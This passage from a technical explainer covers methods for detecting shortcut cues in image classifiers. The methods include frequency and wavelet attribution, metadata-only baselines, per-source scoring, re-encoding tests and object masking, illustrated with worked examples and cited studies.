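$$\text{score} = \big|\mathcal F[x\cdot\nabla x]\big| - \big|\mathcal F[x]\big|$$

$x$ is the picture and $\nabla x$ is the gradient of the error with respect to its pixels. If we use the stripe detector's gradient instead, the stripes get $960-160=800$ and the average grey level gets $160-960=-800$, so this score ranks the two correctly.

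But the result depends on the gradient's scale. If the same gradient were 100 times smaller, the stripes would score about −150, and the six components absent from the row would rank above them with scores of zero. With this formula, a very confident network has a tiny error gradient, so its ranking could mostly reflect which components are weak.

Liu and colleagues tested the score by deleting the lowest-ranked components. A vision transformer kept its original prediction for 80% of images with 8% of the components left, and ResNet-50 kept it for 70% of images with 10% left. Ranking pixels instead of components worked much worse. Like dominant frequency maps, these results show that a small set of frequencies can be enough for a prediction. They don't show that the method finds shortcuts, because Liu and colleagues did not plant any.

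### Keeping some of the location

Wavelets, the short bursts of wave described in the first section, are a compromise between pixels and frequencies. The simplest wavelet transform splits the eight-pixel row into neighbouring pairs and records each pair's average, 120, and half the difference between its pixels, 20. Applying the same step to the averages gives coarser scales. Brightening the third pixel from 100 to 108 altered all eight Fourier values, but at the finest wavelet scale it changes only the second pair, to an average of 124 and a half-difference of 16.

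*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) computes gradients for wavelet values instead of pixels. It either averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image or uses integrated gradients. The resulting map shows where the network is sensitive and how fine the detail is there. Fur would appear at a fine scale only on the animal, while a processing trace might appear at the same scale across the whole image.

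The wavelet version of integrated gradients was tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by adding the highest-scoring parts to an empty picture and measuring how quickly the class probability rose. It scored 0.447, against 0.364 for Grad-CAM and 0.113 for ordinary integrated gradients. When the highest-scoring parts were deleted instead, where a low score is better, it got 0.049 and the best pixel method got 0.113. The paper lists the difference between the wavelet method's two scores as 0.370, though these figures give 0.398, but the ranking is the same either way. Part of the advantage may come from the test, because a few coarse wavelets already make a blurred but recognisable picture, while a few pixels make a scatter of dots.

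Adding up the importance at each scale gives a rough frequency profile. Kasmi and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones, which agrees with earlier filtering experiments. An older method, in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023), masks parts of the wavelet transform and records how the prediction changes. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies this method to aerial photographs of solar panels, where each scale corresponds to a size on the ground. For example, details one or two pixels wide are 10 to 20 centimetres across. A researcher can therefore judge whether the network depends on details that a different camera might not capture.

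The drawback is coarse frequency resolution. Each scale covers a doubling of frequency, so waves with 60 and 100 cycles across a picture 224 pixels wide fall into the same scale. A very faint wave may also remain hidden, because the score at each place still mixes it with any fur or grass there.

### High frequencies in a defect detector

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used a frequency explanation to find a weakness, which they then confirmed. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They studied models that learn without labels for the task, including a simple detector of manufacturing defects. The detector compares a new picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of flawless products, and reports a defect if even the most similar ones differ too much.

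The detector averaged an F1 score of 0.92 across five kinds of product. Heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but some of the detector's output score came from the background. The researchers then added a virtual layer with a cosine transform to break the output score down by both pixel and frequency. Most of the background's contribution came from high frequencies.

In one test, researchers changed the software that shrinks the pictures. The original method copied the nearest pixel, and the new one smoothed the picture as it shrank it, which is normally an improvement. The simple detector's F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The score of a more sophisticated detector, PatchCore, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Adding a blur at the input raised the simple detector's score under the new method to 0.93, and PatchCore's to 0.96.

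This is good evidence that the detector depended on high frequencies, but they may not have been a shortcut in the sense used here, a cue that predicts the label. Suppose fine noise adds 8 points to every picture's score, a defect adds 4, and the alarm sounds at 10. A flawless product scores 8 and a defective one 12. If smoother resizing cuts the noise's contribution to 5 points, the defective product scores 9 and passes. The noise never helped to tell the two products apart, and an alarm set at 7 would separate them again. Kauffmann and colleagues report that the new resizing lowered the scores of all the pictures, which fits this explanation.

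The high-frequency finding applies only to the defect detectors. Kauffmann and colleagues found that encoders such as CLIP relied on visible features. Adding a logo to every truck picture lowered a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, and removing the parts of the network that responded most to text restored accuracy to 85.0%.

### What a frequency score leaves open

A high score for a frequency can't show whether the cue is legitimate. The JPEG block grid repeats 28 times across an unresized picture 224 pixels wide, and the slats of a fence could also repeat 28 times across it. Both patterns contribute to the same frequency component, so that component will score high for a model that uses either one.

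In Vielhaben and colleagues' study of heart recordings, the most relevant component for 44.3% of heartbeats was the zero frequency, which is the average of the signal. Cardiologists don't use this average, so the researchers call relying on it a Clever Hans strategy. But each recording contained one heartbeat padded to 1.5 seconds, so the average may partly reflect how long the beat lasted, which could be medically relevant.

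A frequency can also score highly because it has a large amplitude, since the relevance formula multiplies by amplitude. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Clark and colleagues showed that heat maps give extra importance to conspicuous marks whether or not the network has learned to use them, and frequency scores might have a similar bias.

### A baseline trained on metadata alone

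Before training an image model, a developer can check how well the labels can be predicted without the pictures. The developer first makes a table of everything known about each file, such as its format, width, height, size in bytes, JPEG step sizes, camera or scanner, institution, date, ID and position in the folder. A simple classifier, such as a set of decision trees, is then trained to predict the label from the table. It should use the same training and test split as the image model, with all files from the same patient or photographer on the same side of the split.

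A score well above chance means the label leaks into the file data, as with the mammography serial numbers described earlier. If the baseline also beats the image model, as in the hip fracture study, the image model's score is weak evidence that it recognises the disease.

The baseline shows what a model could exploit, but not whether the image model exploits it. That would require the metadata to leave a trace in the pixels and the model to use that trace. A linear probe or a count of nearest neighbours can check whether the trace has reached an encoder's output. In photographs from Flickr, Ramos and colleagues found that 70.0% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP encoder came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% in a DINOv2 encoder and about 50% by chance. They did not mask the photographs for this count, so similar subjects may explain some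 of the result.

A low score from a metadata-only baseline is weak evidence that there is no shortcut. The metadata may never have included the cue, or a website may have deleted it from the header while its trace stayed in the pixels. Fields such as a patient's age may predict the label for legitimate reasons, so they belong in a separate baseline.

### Scoring within each source

If the baseline shows that the source predicts the label, overall accuracy is hard to interpret. Suppose a test set has 500 positive and 500 negative images, and 80% of the positives but only 20% of the negatives come from source A. The rest come from source B. A rule that labels everything from A positive and everything from B negative gets 400 positives and 400 negatives right, for 80% accuracy. A model with 85% accuracy gets only 50 more images right than this rule, so its overall accuracy is little evidence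 that it uses more than the source. Testing that requires scoring the model within each source.

Even then, plain accuracy can mislead, because source A has 400 positives and 100 negatives. The table compares the source rule with two invented models. Their results in source B are the same as in A but with positives and negatives swapped, so each one's overall accuracy equals its accuracy within A.

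| Classifier | Positives from A it gets right | Negatives from A it gets right | Accuracy within A | Balanced accuracy within A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source rule | 400 of 400 | 0 of 100 | 80% | 50% |
| Mostly uses the source | 390 of 400 | 35 of 100 | 85% | 66% |
| Ignores the source | 340 of 400 | 85 of 100 | 85% | 85% |

The last two models have the same accuracy overall and within each source. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for positives and negatives, distinguishes them, as would the AUC within each source. The important images are those that go against the pattern, here the negatives from A and the positives from B. With 100 of each, a rate of 35% has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points.

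Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, using X-rays from two collections. The older NIH collection had no COVID-19 cases, while the newer one, from GitHub, included patients with and without the disease. The detector's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images alone its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

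The test set had 70 positives, all from GitHub, and 70 negatives, of which 45 came from NIH. Labeling every GitHub image positive and every other image negative would therefore have given a balanced accuracy of about 82%, not far below the detector's. The 40% is based on only 25 images, so the true rate is quite uncertain.

The test needs a record of each image's source, and at least one source must contain both labels. The NIH images had only one label, so they couldn't show whether the detector recognised COVID-19. A source can also contain smaller sources, such as the wards and the emergency department at Mount Sinai, so scoring within that hospital would still have rewarded a model for recognising which machine took the image.

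### Testing on unseen sources

Another test is to train the model without one source, test it on that source, and repeat this for each source. A large drop in performance means that something the model relied on did not work as well on the new source. That may be a shortcut, but the new hospital may also have sicker patients, worse images or a different way of assigning labels. Comparing the model's AUC with that of a model trained on the new source helps to show whether the test set is hard or the original model failed to transfer.

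Testing a classifier on images from an unseen source can expose a shortcut only if the source breaks the link between the cue and the label. A classifier that relies on signs of a portable X-ray machine, for example, may still score well at another hospital because the same shortcut works there. Wang and colleagues searched for frequency shortcuts in ImageNet networks and concluded that current out-of-distribution benchmarks often overlook them.

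### Re-encoding one group

If one class consists of PNG files and the other of JPEG files, a developer can save copies of the PNG images as JPEGs, at the quality setting used for the other class, and count how many predictions change. Suppose a detector recognises 480 of 500 generated images stored as PNG files, but only 120 of the JPEG copies. Its prediction changes for 360 images that look the same to a person. Re-saving the real photographs, which are already JPEGs, serves as a control. If only 5 of their predictions change, general instability doesn't explain the 360 changes.

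Compression may also have erased a generator's genuine marks, so the developer should repeat the test on photographs never saved as JPEGs, as Grommelt and colleagues did.

Altering every image in the same way would miss most of the effect, as it did in the tests on encoders.

Converting a JPEG to PNG leaves the pixels identical, so every prediction should stay the same. If any prediction changes, either the loading software treats the two formats differently or the model has access to file information other than the pixels. Deleting the header or renaming the file can be used as a test in the same way. Unchanged predictions don't rule out that the model uses compression traces, because the PNG copy still contains them.

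The same procedure works for any step that a developer can repeat, such as resizing, sharpening or converting brightness levels. Kauffmann and colleagues, for example, changed the resizing method. Adding a cue works too, as Vielhaben and colleagues did when they added the noise to other digits. But nobody can retake an old X-ray with another scanner, and imitating that scanner's sharpening or noise will reproduce only part of the trace it leaves in an image.

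### Masking the object

A model that can predict the label without the object must be using something else. To test for this, a developer covers the object in every picture, trains a new model on what remains, and checks whether it does better than guessing. The cover should have the same size and position in every picture, because a cover that follows the object's outline reveals its shape. It must also be large enough to hide the object, like the 95% cover that Ramos and colleagues used.

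A small fraction of the picture may be enough to detect a diffuse cue. The faint wave from the section on training separated cats from dogs by 15.8 standard deviations in a full picture of independent pixels. With only 5% of the pixels left, the separation is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.05}$, which reduces it to about 3.5 standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between the two classes still classifies 96% of the pictures correctly.

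If a new model trained on pictures with the object covered can still predict the labels, the dataset contains a cue outside the object. That cue may be fair evidence, as water is for a boat, and the original model may not use it. Testing the original model on the covered pictures is more direct. If it still gives the right labels, it doesn't need the object, but a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because these pictures are unlike anything it has processed before. Covering the object also can't reveal a cue that lies only on the object, such as a fine pattern that sharpening adds to fur but not to a smooth wall.

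### Why a test for one cue misses another

An intervention compares pictures that differ in one respect and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a model's score is

$$S = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \text{(evidence from the object)}$$

where $c_1$ is the strength of a compression trace and $c_2$ that of a scanner trace. Changing the compression by $\Delta c_1$ changes the score by $w_1\Delta c_1$. The scanner's weight $w_2$ doesn't appear in the result, so it could be zero or enormous.

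Removing a cue can leave a model's predictions unchanged even when the model uses that cue. Suppose two traces each add 6 points to the score, and the model answers "positive" above 5. Removing either trace lowers the score from 12 to 6, so the answer stays "positive". Recording scores as well as labels helps detect the cue, as does removing suspected cues together.

Searching for an unknown cue requires tests that don't depend on specifying the cue in advance. Frequency attribution covers the whole spectrum, a metadata baseline can include every recorded field, and images from unseen sources may differ in many ways at once. These tests can suggest a possible cue, which a developer can then test with a specific intervention. Adebayo and colleagues found explanations ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this for some methods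 and proposes a measure for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown cues.

| Cue | Tests that can reveal it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tag or token | Covering it, or pasting it onto other images | Fourier attribution, re-encoding |
| Faint wave or narrow frequency band | Frequency attribution followed by filtering; masking the object | Heat maps; a metadata baseline |
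| Compression or resizing trace | Re-encoding or resizing one group; a metadata baseline that includes format and size | Altering all images alike; converting JPEG files to PNG |
| Camera, scanner or hospital trace | Scoring within each source; unseen sources; masking the object | A random test split; deleting the header |
| Metadata given to the model | Changing the field while keeping the pixels | Heat maps; any test that changes only the image |
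| Texture of the object itself | Renditions without the texture; the same texture on other objects | Masking the object; unseen photographs with the same texture |
| Cue that nobody has listed | Unseen sources, if the cue is absent or reversed there; frequency attribution, if the cue is narrow in frequency | Any intervention on another cue |
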